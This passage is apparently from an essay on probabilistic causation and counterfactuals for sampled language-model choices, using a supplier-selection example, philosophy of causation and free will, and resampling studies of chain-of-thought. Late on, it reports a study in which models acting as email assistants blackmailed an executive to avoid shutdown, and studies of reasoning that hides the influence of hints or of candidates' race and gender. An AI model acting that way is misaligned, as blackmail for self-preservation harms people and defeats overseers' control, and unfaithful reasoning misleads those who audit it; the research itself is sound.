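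All three samplers produce the same output distributions, so running the model a million times with the consideration and a million times without it would not distinguish them. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, point out that there may be infinitely many possible mechanisms, and compute upper and lower bounds over all of them. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that, without added assumptions about the mechanism, such bounds are often too wide to be useful, sometimes running from 0 to 1. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to narrow the bounds.

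One reply is that the firm doesn't have to guess the mechanism, because somebody wrote the sampler's code. If the code uses a list in a fixed order, that is how the choice came about, and it doesn't matter that a different program would have produced the same probabilities. This seems right but incomplete. The provider of a language model can look up how its software draws tokens, whereas a doctor cannot inspect the noise in a patient's illness.

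But the reply has an uncomfortable consequence if two companies offer the same model with the same output distribution, and one lists the options in a fixed order while the other puts the more probable option first. In the close case, B's lateness would have moved the model in 54% of its choices of A at the first company and 76% at the second. The firm would learn something about the companies' software from this difference, but it is hard to believe the firm would learn anything about how much lateness matters to the model.

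The other reply is to select a coupling by a general principle. Oberst and Sontag propose counterfactual stability. Suppose the actual outcome i had probability p_i and would have probability p′_i in the counterfactual case. Under stability, the outcome could have been j instead only if p′_j/p_j is greater than p′_i/p_i, meaning that the change favoured j relative to i. With two options, stability implies monotonicity, so the probability of necessity in the close case is 0.54.

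Chatzi and colleagues found that the choice of sampler affects real text. They replaced Gumbel-max with a sampler that uses one random number to pick from a fixed list and is not guaranteed to satisfy stability. The regenerated answers then differed more from the originals, but still less than answers generated with fresh noise.

Stability determines less when there are more options. In the example with three suppliers, removing the consideration makes both B and C more likely relative to A, so stability allows a choice of A to change to either. It does fix the share of A choices that change at 40%, which may be all the firm needs to know. But it does so only because the consideration helped A more than it helped B or C. Suppose the consideration had instead raised A from 0.45 to 0.5 and B from 0.15 to 0.3, while lowering C from 0.4 to 0.2. Stability would then allow anywhere from 10% to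 40% of A choices to change.

Ravfogel and colleagues base a further argument for Gumbel noise on a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927. In Thurstone's model, each option has a fixed value plus independent noise, and the option with the largest total wins. If a model chooses among more than two options this way and its choices follow the softmax formula, the noise must be Gumbel noise. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they adopt Thurstone's model mainly because of precedent. Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, would choose the mechanism by a quantitative criterion, such as how precisely it lets researchers estimate the effects of treatments. That criterion suits researchers who want precise estimates, but lower variance doesn't make a mechanism more likely to be the true one.

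Sander Beckers rejects the search for a coupling. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), he argues that a language model with sampling on is meant to be random, and that how a computer simulates that randomness is an implementation detail. In his view, to find out what the model might have output for a different prompt, one should simply run it on that prompt. On this approach, the probability of necessity in the close case is 0.62.

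Beckers gives the example of a sampler that uses the time of execution as its seed. A user runs a prompt on Tuesday and asks what the model would probably have said to a different prompt. If we take the seed into account, the answer can change when the user adds "and if it had been Wednesday", although the day has nothing to do with either prompt. He also thinks that stability is a bias towards the actual output, which is useful for some purposes but not for explanation, where the aim is to find small changes to the prompt that would have changed the answer.

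According to Beckers, stability can be had without Gumbel noise by excluding the outcomes it forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Under his rule, in the close case, a run ending in A would have ended in B 62% of the time without the sentence, and a run ending in B would certainly still have ended in B. Averaged over all runs, that makes B 69% likely without the sentence, but the model actually picks it 62% of the time. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, hold that the counterfactuals for individual runs should average out to what the model really does under the changed conditions. Shared noise and fresh noise both meet this requirement.

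Pona and colleagues have their own objection to holding the noise fixed for each token. The same token can mean different things in different prompts. In their example, a model playing an adventure game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual game it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the noise makes the model more likely to pick option 2 again, although hiding was cautious and facing the lion would be reckless. They propose carrying over the meaning of the choice rather than its token. The firm can avoid this problem by keeping the labels "A" and "B" attached to the same suppliers.

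### Whether there is a fact about what the model would have picked

The test assumes that "without the sentence, the model would have picked B" is either true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements can be true when the outcome is a matter of chance.

On David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, the statement is true if the model picks B in all the possible situations that lack the sentence but otherwise resemble the actual one as closely as possible. If the model picks B in some of these and A in others, then it might have picked either, and it is false both that it would have picked B and that it would have picked A. Robert Stalnaker's theory selects a single closest situation, so one of the two statements must be true. If nothing determines which situation is closest, it is indeterminate which statement is true.

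Alan Hájek takes the first line of thought further. If there was any chance that the model would pick A, then it might have picked A, so it is false that it would have picked B. The argument applies even if the chance of A was one in a million. Since physics seems to leave a tiny chance of almost anything, Hájek concludes that most of the counterfactuals people assert are false.

This affects what the 0.62 for fresh noise can mean. Stalnaker can treat it as the probability that "the model would have picked B" is true. For Lewis and Hájek, if the draw is genuinely chancy and nothing about it carries over to the counterfactual case, that statement is false, but it is true that the model would have had a 62% chance of picking B.

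But there may be reason to hold the draw fixed even when the chance is genuine. In an example usually credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, someone declines to bet on a truly random coin toss, and the coin lands heads. Most people accept that this person would have won if they had bet on heads. People who accept this hold the result of the toss fixed because the bet could not have influenced it.

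A random number from radioactive decay is just as independent of the prompt. If the number was 0.5, it seems fair to say that it would still have been 0.5 without the sentence about B, and that the sampler would then have selected B. So Lewis's distinction between genuine and counterfeit chance may matter less here than whether the noise is an event separate from the choice. In a real sampler it is separate, because the sampler draws a number and then uses it. In Beckers's idealised version, the selection of the token is itself the chance event, so there is no separate draw to hold fixed.

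### Whether the noise bears on the model's reasons

Even if there is a fact about what the model would have picked, it may be the wrong kind of fact to show whether a reason moved the model. In the two runs of the close case where the random numbers were 0.5 and 0.3, the prompt and the logits were the same, and the model answered A both times. The random number played no part in computing the logits. Yet on this view, B's lateness moved the model in the first run but not in the second.

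A defender can point out that whether one person's vote decided an election depends on how everyone else voted, and nobody finds that strange. Whether the sentence was decisive can likewise depend on the random draw. It is reasonable to ask whether it was decisive, especially if someone wants to know whether a loss would have happened without a particular error in the prompt. But a voter whose vote was not decisive still voted for a reason, and we can't learn that reason from the other votes.

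Two considerations that support the same choice cause another difficulty. In the version of the close case where A's lower price contributes 1 of its lead of 1.5, Gumbel-max divides the choices of A as follows:

| Share of the choices of A | Without lateness | Without price | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | B | B | B |
| 30% | B | A | B |
| 24% | A | A | B |
| 22% | A | A | A |

In the third row, deleting either consideration alone leaves the choice at A, but deleting both changes it to B. By this test, neither consideration moved the model, although the model would not have picked A without at least one of them. The firm could delete both together, but would learn only that the pair mattered.

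The view does better with a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In the earlier example, about 3% of the choices of A followed a line about price and no line about delivery, yet on the probability-raising view lateness had still moved the model. Suppose the noise is shared so that adding the sentence about lateness never removes a line about delivery. Deleting the sentence from those runs then changes neither the line about price nor the answer, so the sentence did not move the model in them, which seems correct.

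This view fits other runs less well. In about 16% of the choices of A that follow a line about delivery, the model would have written about price without the sentence about B's lateness, but would still have picked A because the noise for the final answer favoured A so strongly. Holding the noise fixed implies that B's lateness did not move the model in these runs, even though the sentence put delivery into the reasoning and the answer followed from a text that discussed delivery.

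## The view that the reason must have worked through the actual reasoning

Another view is that B's lateness moved the model only if it affected the choice through the reasoning that led to A in this particular run. If the sentence about B's lateness made one line of argument more likely, but the model reached A by a different one, then on this view the sentence played no part in the choice.

Suppose the model always reasons about either reliability or cost before it answers, and the sentence "B often delivers late" raises the chance that it reasons about reliability from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose also that the sentence has no other effect on the answer. In the first version of the example, A does better on reliability and the two suppliers cost about the same. In the second, A is far cheaper but sometimes sends damaged goods, so reasoning about reliability favours A less strongly.

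| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A after reasoning about reliability | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Chance of A after reasoning about cost | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| p(A) without the sentence | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| p(A) with the sentence | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Each p(A) is a weighted average over the two routes. In the first version, for instance, p(A) with the sentence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

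In the first version the sentence makes A more likely, so on the probability-raising view it moved the model in every run that ended in A. But in 26% of those runs the model reasoned about cost, and once it began doing so, A had a 0.5 chance with or without the sentence. The sentence therefore seems to have done nothing in those runs.

In the second version the sentence makes A less likely, so on the probability-raising view it can't have moved the model to pick A. But in 48% of the runs where the model picks A, it first reasons about reliability. In one of these runs, it might have written that late deliveries would hurt the firm more than the occasional damaged box, and that A was therefore the better supplier. It would be strange to deny that B's lateness was the model's reason for picking A in that run.

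### Golfers, wizards and motives for murder

Philosophers found both patterns long before anyone sampled from a language model. In an example from Deborah Rosen, a golfer slices her drive well to the right of the hole, but the ball hits a tree trunk and bounces in for a hole-in-one. The slice caused the hole-in-one even though it made one less likely.

Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, replies that causal claims compare the cause with a specific alternative. The slice made a hole-in-one more likely than not swinging at all would have, so it caused the hole-in-one relative to that alternative. A clean hit would have made a hole-in-one more likely still, so relative to a clean hit, the ball went in despite the slice.

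This reply works quite well for the second version of the supplier example. Including the sentence makes A less likely than deleting it would, mainly because the sentence brings up reliability. If the firm instead replaced it with "B always delivers on time", the replacement would presumably bring up reliability just as often while giving the model a reason to prefer B, so the original sentence probably makes A more likely than the replacement would. This second comparison separates the effect of the claim about B from the effect of bringing up reliability.

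Choosing a better alternative doesn't help with the first version, where the sentence raises the probability of A without seeming to do anything. Schaffer (2000) gives a case of this kind in *Overlappings*. Merlin casts a spell with a 0.5 chance of turning the king and the prince into frogs. Morgana independently casts one with a 0.5 chance of turning the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince become frogs, and the queen doesn't. Morgana's spell raised the prince's chance from 0.5 to 0.75, but it failed, because otherwise the queen would be a frog too.

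Lewis's requirement that a cause raise the chance by a large factor doesn't rule out Morgana's spell as a cause. Schaffer points out that we can make her spell as strong as we like and Merlin's as weak. If Merlin's has a 0.01 chance of working and Morgana's has a 0.9 chance, hers raises the prince's risk about ninetyfold, but it still did nothing if the queen is unharmed.

In Schaffer's other example, a man kills his terminally ill, heavily insured wife with tears in his eyes. The jury believes that people who kill out of mercy always cry and people who kill out of greed always smile, so it can conclude that his greed made the killing more likely but was not his motive. This is Davidson's problem of the agent who has two reasons and acts on one, and the jury uses the tears to tell which reason the man acted on. A model's written reasoning could serve as the same sort of evidence, provided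 that text about cost reliably goes with choosing on cost.

### When there is no fact about which cause did it

Some philosophers doubt that we can always pick out one cause like this. Hitchcock describes two people who each have a 50% chance of breaking a rope by pulling alone, and a 75% chance if they pull together. If they pull together and it breaks, asking whose pull really broke it seems misguided. But if two gunmen with the same chances fire at a vase, and only the first one's bullet hits it, the second gunman clearly didn't break the vase.

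Hitchcock calls the idea behind the rope case a "probability pool". Each cause contributes to the chance of the effect, then the effect happens or it doesn't, and there is nothing more to say about what caused it. Lewis and the philosopher Paul Humphreys think all chancy causation works like this. Hitchcock thinks only some of it does, and that philosophers still have to work out which cases do.

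For a language model, the boundary is fairly easy to draw. When the answer is a single token, price and lateness both add to A's logit lead, and the software then makes one draw. This is a probability pool, so neither consideration can be singled out as the one that produced a particular A. A model that reasons first makes hundreds or thousands of draws before it answers, and each leaves a token in the text. Those tokens can distinguish one run from another. The view that the reason must have worked through the actual reasoning is therefore distinctive only for models that write before they choose. In the close case, where the answer is one token, it has to treat every choice of A alike.

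### Raising the probability of the process

Requiring some process that connects the cause to the effect isn't enough to fix the problem, as Hitchcock explains. Light and sound travel from the second gunman to the vase, so a process connects them too, but not one of the right kind. And a bodyguard who steps in front of a bullet causes the target to survive, though no relevant process runs from the bodyguard to the target. The requirement is even weaker for a language model, which computes every token from all the text before it, so every sentence of the prompt is connected to every answer.

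Schaffer's repair combines the two ideas. He developed it in his dissertation, *Causation and the Probabilities of Processes* (1999), and in a 2001 article. On this account, a cause raises the probability of the process that produced the effect, where a process is a sequence of events linked by laws of nature. Morgana's spell wasn't a cause because it didn't change the probability of the process that ran from Merlin's spell to the prince.

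The account gives sensible verdicts on the supplier example:

- In the first version, the probability that the model reasons about cost and then picks A is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 without the sentence and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 with it. The sentence halved the probability of what happened in those runs, so it didn't move the model.
- In the second version, the probability that the model reasons about reliability and then picks A is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 without the sentence and 0.36 with it. The sentence tripled the probability of this process, so it did move the model, even though it made A less likely overall.

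Schaffer's account also helps with the runs that caused trouble when the noise was held fixed. In those runs, the sentence put delivery into the reasoning, but the model would have picked A anyway. The sentence raised the probability of a line about delivery followed by A from about 0.23 to 0.79, so on this account the sentence moved the model.

The main difficulty is deciding how finely to describe the process. A firm with access to the model's probabilities could calculate how likely the exact text of a run was with and without the sentence. But much of the ratio between those two probabilities might come from wording. The sentence could make one phrasing of the cost argument more likely while making cost arguments as a whole less likely. Whether it raised the probability of the process would then depend on whether the process is the phrasing or the argument. *Causes and probability-raisers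 of processes* objects to Schaffer's account more generally, presenting counterexamples and concluding that its central idea is mistaken.

### Blocking the other route

Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, applies a probabilistic causal model to the same cases. In his example, two mafia bosses want a police chief dead. Corleone orders Sonny to shoot him, and Barzini orders Turk to do it. Sonny shoots with probability 0.9 and, if he shoots, kills the chief with probability 0.5. Turk gets an opportunity only if Sonny doesn't shoot. In that case, Turk shoots with probability 0.9 and, if he shoots, kills the chief with probability 0.9. Sonny in fact shoots and kills the chief.

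With both orders in place, the chief's chance of dying was 0.531. Without Corleone's order it would have been 0.81, because Turk is a much better shot. Without Barzini's it would have been 0.45. So Corleone's order caused the death even though it made the death less likely. Barzini's order made it more likely but didn't cause it.

Roughly, Fenton-Glynn counts an event as a cause if there is some way of fixing other events, away from the route under examination, that satisfies two conditions:

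1. With those events fixed, the cause raises the probability of the effect.
2. The probability stays above what it would have been without the cause when any of the remaining events are also set to what actually happened.

If we hold fixed that Turk doesn't shoot, the chief's chance of dying is about 0.45 with Corleone's order and close to zero without it. The chance with the order rises to 0.5 when we add that Sonny did shoot. Barzini's order fails the second condition because it could only have worked through Turk, who never fired.

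In the first version of the supplier example, the sentence raises the probability of A from 0.59 to 0.77. But in a run where the model reasoned about cost, setting the reasoning to what it actually was lowers the probability to 0.5. This is below 0.59, so the sentence fails the second condition.

The second version is harder. To show that the sentence worked through reliability, we have to stop reasoning about cost from affecting the answer, perhaps by having software delete it before the model answers. Let q be the probability that the model picks A with no reasoning. Then p(A) is 0.36 + 0.4q with the sentence and 0.12 + 0.8q without it, so the sentence raises p(A) only if q is below 0.6. In the mafia case the corresponding probability is about zero, since the chief survives if nobody shoots. But a model can pick A without reasoning, and may well do so more than 60% of the time when A is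 far cheaper.

If so, Fenton-Glynn's definition implies that B's lateness didn't move the model, even in a run where the model cited it in A's favour. This makes some sense, because bringing up reliability would then hurt A. But whether lateness was the reason in this run shouldn't depend on what the model does when someone deletes its reasoning. Schaffer's account avoids this problem and seems the better fit here, despite the difficulty about wording.

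These repairs have a drawback. Glynn (2011), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, complains that earlier repairs of the probability-raising idea handle many standard cases only by excluding causes that directly lower the probability of their effects. This may not matter much for language models. Such a cause would be a sentence that reduced A's lead at the final token and still moved the model to pick A, and it is hard to think of a convincing example.

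### Resampling from the middle of a model's reasoning

Anyone applying this view needs to know how much each part of the reasoning contributed to the answer. Researchers measure this by cutting the reasoning off at some point, having the model continue from there many times, and counting the answers. In the first version of the supplier example, p(A) would be 0.77 just before the model chose its subject, 0.95 just after it started on reliability, and 0.5 just after it started on cost. So in a run where the model started on cost and still chose A, the choice of subject made A less likely.

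In an early experiment of this kind, described in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, now several generations old, 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each token of an answer, they tried every alternative the model gave a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They looked for points where the distribution of final answers changed suddenly. They found at least one such point in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to exam questions and none of the answers to a simple coin-flip puzzle.

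In one case, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the model's most likely answer until it wrote that another actress, Mia Sara, had been born on the date in the question. After that, it almost always answered Mia Sara. In a maths problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket for an unnecessary aside. So the course of a run can depend on a random draw that is unrelated to the merits of any answer.

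Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. They chose ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. The researchers sampled 100 continuations from each sentence, and compared the final answers when the model wrote that sentence with the answers when it wrote one with a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more, on average, than sentences that did the calculations.

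One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by reasoning that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply. It went on to reach the correct answer, 19. Bogdan and colleagues note that a common alternative method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, misses the importance of this sentence because at that point the model had a good plan but had not yet carried it out.

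Macar and colleagues used resampling to test whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that influence its choice. In their scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. They collected 20 reasoning texts from each of four open models, all ending in blackmail, and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Some of the texts included statements that the model's survival mattered more than ethics.

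Deleting such a declaration once may not be enough, because the model can write the same thing again later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. Declarations about survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models used blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

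This is good evidence against taking a stated reason at face value, but weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part. Macar and colleagues present it as a null result and acknowledge that a model could represent a goal internally without the text reflecting it. The emails about the shutdown also remained in the prompt. And when the model writes that it plans to threaten the executive, it is stating what it will do rather than why, so that sentence's large effect doesn't make it the motivating reason.

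Backups are a problem here too. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on a single important step often leaves the answer unchanged, because the model can recover it from other steps. Bogdan and colleagues also list overdetermined steps as a limitation of their method. A step that the model would have replaced may still be the one it used, just as Sonny killed the chief although Turk was waiting. Keeping a deleted idea from returning partly implements Fenton-Glynn's solution, which is to hold the backup fixed, but it doesn't stop a different argument from leading to the same conclusion.

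The result also depends on where the inserted text comes from. Macar and colleagues found that sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect when they were written by hand or taken from other models and inserted into the reasoning. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. An experimenter who inserts "but B is often late" and sees no change may only have shown that the model ignores text that doesn't fit its reasoning.

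### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The model may reach its answer partly or wholly without the written reasoning, although the discussion so far assumes otherwise. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. The second path is always open because the model still has access to the prompt when it computes the final token. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models frequently followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer.

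The supplier example assumed there was no shortcut. Suppose instead that, after reasoning about cost, the model picks A 70% of the time when the prompt includes the sentence about lateness and 50% of the time when it doesn't. The sentence then contributed to some choices that seem to rest on cost alone. The firm could detect this by keeping the reasoning, deleting the sentence from the prompt and resampling only the answer.

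Macar and colleagues ran a closely related experiment on the DeepSeek model used in the maths experiment. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which the remark made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one text that ended in the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the beginning of this text into a prompt without the remark, had the model continue it 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer beginnings.

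The more of the text they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The remark had therefore worked at least partly through reasoning that never mentioned it. As one sign of this, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the remark was in the prompt. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", and think it describes these texts better than the idea that the model settles on an answer first and then invents a justification.

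They found something similar with job applications. Across eight résumés, differences in the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between candidates with stereotypically Black female names and those with white male names, although the reasoning almost never mentioned race or gender. That figure comes from a regression rather than resampling, and the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

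Nudging makes the two-route example harder to judge. Even if a run discusses only cost, the sentence about B's lateness might have influenced the choice by making the model less likely to double-check a price comparison that favoured A. In that case, the topic of the reasoning is a poor guide to what moved the model, and the jury's inference from tears to mercy doesn't apply.

In other cases the answer seems to be settled before the reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of each answer after every step of reasoning in several families of models. The models typically shifted sharply from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning finished. Steps after this shift, the commitment boundary, left the probability of the answer unchanged. Stopping at the boundary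 shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. If the model first mentions B's lateness after the boundary, that mention did not lead it to A, though the sentence about lateness in the prompt may have had its effect earlier.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns the same idea into a score for a whole text. It cuts the reasoning after every token, forces an answer, and averages the gap between the answer's probability at each cut and its probability after the full text. A score of zero means the answer depends on the question alone. But any method that forces early answers can undervalue a plan whose benefit comes later, such as the one in sentence 13. A low score also wouldn't show that B's lateness had no influence, because it might have affected the answer directly from the prompt, without going through the reasoning.

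*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the internal features a model uses when it reasons in writing with those it uses when it answers directly. On average, the shared features accounted for 88% of the causal effect of all the features that predict the answer, and their effect was similar in both cases. This suggests that written reasoning and direct answering rely on much of the same internal processing, so finding that one was active would not rule out the other.

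Internal signals can also mislead. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) predicted that answers would depend especially heavily on steps where the model seemed to make progress that its text didn't show, but its interventions suggested the opposite.

Resampling can't identify what happens inside the model between one token and the next. This is less of a limitation than it seems when comparing two runs of the same prompt, because the model's internal state depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far, apart from small numerical differences. Two runs with identical text are therefore in the same state. If B's lateness led to the choice of A in one run but not the other, the difference must come from the tokens sampled, though a reader might not recognise anything in those tokens as a reason.

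## The view that reasons explain the model's tendencies and not the single draw

Two runs of the close case can start from the same prompt and end in different choices. Before the draw, the runs don't differ in anything relevant to the suppliers' merits. Then one random number gives A and the other gives B. Someone may conclude from this that "B often delivers late" helps explain why the model picks A about 82% of the time, but that no further fact about reasons explains why this run produced A.

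Much of the thinking behind this view comes from debates about human free will. Libertarians in those debates believe that people have free will and that they couldn't have it if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything they did. They therefore have to explain how someone can make an undetermined choice for a reason.

### Reasons as influences on a propensity

Timothy O'Connor, a libertarian about free will, holds that in a free decision the person directly causes an intention to act, and that this can't be reduced to causation by the person's beliefs and desires. On his view, reasons matter because they structure the person's power to decide, which he describes as a "structured propensity" (quoted in Buckareff, *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?*). At any moment, each decision open to the person has a definite objective probability, above 0 and below 1, which changes continuously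 as influences on the person change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, while criticising O'Connor, gives the example of lightning that starts a brush fire after a drought. The dryness of the brush didn't produce the flash, but in wetter brush the flash would have been less likely to start a fire. In a language model, the considerations in the prompt are like the dry brush and the random number is like the lightning.

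O'Connor's account of propensities fits a language model well, since softmax gives every option a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and considerations in the prompt change those probabilities. But O'Connor also thinks there is a reason for the individual decision. Someone who decides to act forms an intention that includes a goal, and that goal is the reason for which they decided. The view that reasons explain only tendencies includes the propensities but leaves out the reason for the individual decision.

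When a model answers with a single token, it is hard to see what the second part could add. *A New Role for Rollbacks* recounts Derk Pereboom's argument that if people could freely decide either way each time, it would be an incredible coincidence for the frequencies of their decisions to match the probabilities given by the laws of nature. A model's choices do match its probabilities, because the sampler draws from the probabilities the model has computed and nothing makes a further choice between the suppliers. In 10,000 runs of the close case, A's share would almost certainly fall between 80.5% and 83%.

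Robert Kane, another libertarian, is most interested in choices where people have strong reasons on both sides. In *Free Will*, he argues that a free agent must be able to choose more than one way voluntarily, intentionally and rationally, so it isn't enough that chance could have produced something else. In one of his examples, he means to press the button for coffee without cream, but a chance event in his brain makes him press the one for coffee with cream. He could have done otherwise, but pressing the wrong button was an accident. When people are torn between two options, they would have a reason for choosing either one.

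Suppose the prompt mentions both B's lateness and its longer guarantee. Whichever supplier the model picks, the prompt contains a reason to pick it, so chance can settle the choice and the choice can still be made for a reason.

The rest of Kane's account is harder to apply. He thinks that people make one set of reasons prevail by choosing. He has also proposed that a torn person tries to make both choices at once, so whichever one they make, they succeed at something they were trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it doesn't seem rational to try to make two obviously incompatible choices. A one-token choice contains nothing like either process. Drawing B doesn't change the logits, so the guarantee prevailed over the lateness only in the sense that B was drawn.

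### Replaying the choice

Peter van Inwagen's rollback argument, published in 2000, is meant to show that an undetermined choice can't be free. Alice is deciding whether to lie. After she decides, God returns the universe to exactly its earlier state and lets events unfold again, many times. *Free Acts and Chance* (Buchak 2013) gives figures in which Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000. An observer would conclude that she has a 30% chance of lying each time. Van Inwagen thinks it then looks like a mere matter of chance whether she lies in the next replay, or whether she lied in the original case.

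Buchak divides the argument into three premises:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies would almost certainly settle down to a definite number as the replays continued.
2. If it would settle down, lying had a definite objective probability before Alice chose.
3. If an act has a definite objective probability beforehand, it isn't free.

Buchak attacks the first premise, whereas most critics, including O'Connor, had attacked the third. Van Inwagen seems to rely on the law of large numbers, but that law applies only if each trial has the same probability, and the argument is supposed to prove that Alice's choice has a probability at all. Van Inwagen hasn't ruled out that she would lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90 and tell the truth in the next 900. If this pattern continued, the proportion of lies would swing between about 1/11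 and 10/11 and never settle. Buchak calls the first premise an empirical claim that nobody could test, even in principle.

People routinely run this sort of test on language models. Yagubyan collected 50 verdicts on each pair of responses, and Macar and colleagues collected 100 answers to each hiring prompt. For a one-token choice, the software computes the probability before the draw, so nobody has to infer it from the frequencies. The sampler uses essentially the same probability in every run, so the law of large numbers applies and there is no circularity. Buchak's objection to the first premise therefore doesn't work against the corresponding premise about models.

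But in van Inwagen's replays God restores the whole universe, while the firm restores only the prompt, the model and the settings. If the firm also restored the state of a pseudo-random generator, it would get the same answer every time, apart from small numerical effects. Reruns therefore show that the prompt, and everything the model computed from it, left the choice open, but not that the choice was undetermined. That is enough for the view that reasons explain only tendencies, because the generator's state is not a reason.

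The reruns also don't bear on the third premise. Van Woudenberg (2020), in *On Freedom's Mystery*, separates four things that "chance" might mean in van Inwagen's argument: that the act was unpredictable, that it had no determining cause, that the agent didn't control it, or that the agent didn't intend it. Varied answers show only that the firm can't predict the model's choice from the prompt. The choice still had a determining cause if a pseudo-random generator was used, and the reruns can't settle whether the model controlled or intended it.

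Pruss (2022) doubts that mixed results would count against even a person's control. He thinks that if Alice made the same choice in every replay, that would be evidence against her control, so a proportion that settles between 0 and 1 must be neutral or even count in favour of it. The first step is questionable, because an official who refused the same bribe in a thousand replays would still seem to be in control. The conclusion may still be right, and Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, also argues that choosing differently in different replays need not impair an agent's control.

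Experiments on models also don't show that Alice's choice has a probability. O'Connor thinks that human choices have probabilities, partly because people experience reasons as inclining them more or less strongly. In *Objective Probabilities of Free Choice*, Vicens (2015) replies that neither introspection nor the metaphysics of causation supports particular probabilities.

The best answer to Buchak appeals to reasons. Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, argues that reasons must be able to influence a free choice to different degrees, and he can't see how they could influence an undetermined choice except by making it more or less likely. The probabilities need not be exact, as long as Alice's reasons make telling the truth considerably more likely than lying. Libertarians would then still have to confront the third premise.

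Schlosser allows that Alice has some control. If her reasons raise the probability of lying to 0.7 and then cause her to lie, she has control in the sense that her reasons influence what she does. But she seems to lack control over which of the open options she takes. Whether she therefore lacks free will is a separate question from whether she acts for reasons, and a model might choose for reasons without being free. But the same division applies to the supplier choice. Considerations influence it by setting the odds, and no further consideration selects A over B.

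In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would regard as exercises of free will. A language model's choice is openly randomised, and the draw itself is no different from the toss of a biased coin with a 0.818 chance of landing heads. But the model's odds depend on what the prompt contains about B, and the coin's do not.

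### A pattern of responses across cases

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential account of what it takes to respond to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their account focuses on the "mechanism" behind an action, which is the way the action came about, such as by deliberation. The mechanism must be receptive to reasons, which depends on the agent's ability to understand them, and able to react to them.

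Their test for reacting to reasons is easy to pass. It requires only one possible situation, with the same laws of nature and the same mechanism, in which the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. A man whose agoraphobia would keep him indoors whatever reason he had to go out fails this test, so on their account he isn't responsible for staying in.

Under sampling, a single case is poor evidence that a model meets even this low bar. Softmax gives every option some probability. However good the reason to pick B, and however completely the model ignores it, some random number will still produce B. Whether B came up in response to the reason depends on how the probabilities shift, so it makes sense to restate responsiveness in terms of shifts:

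- a consideration that counts against an option makes the model less likely to choose it;
- a stronger consideration of the same kind produces a larger shift; and
- an irrelevant remark produces no shift.

Here are two imaginary models that respond identically to the sentence about lateness:

| Sentence added to the prompt | p(A), first model | p(A), second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.378 | 0.378 |
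| "B's lorries are green" | 0.378 | 0.818 |
| "B delivered a day late once last year" | 0.500 | 0.818 |
| "B often delivers late" | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| "B's late deliveries have halted customers' production" | 0.953 | 0.818 |

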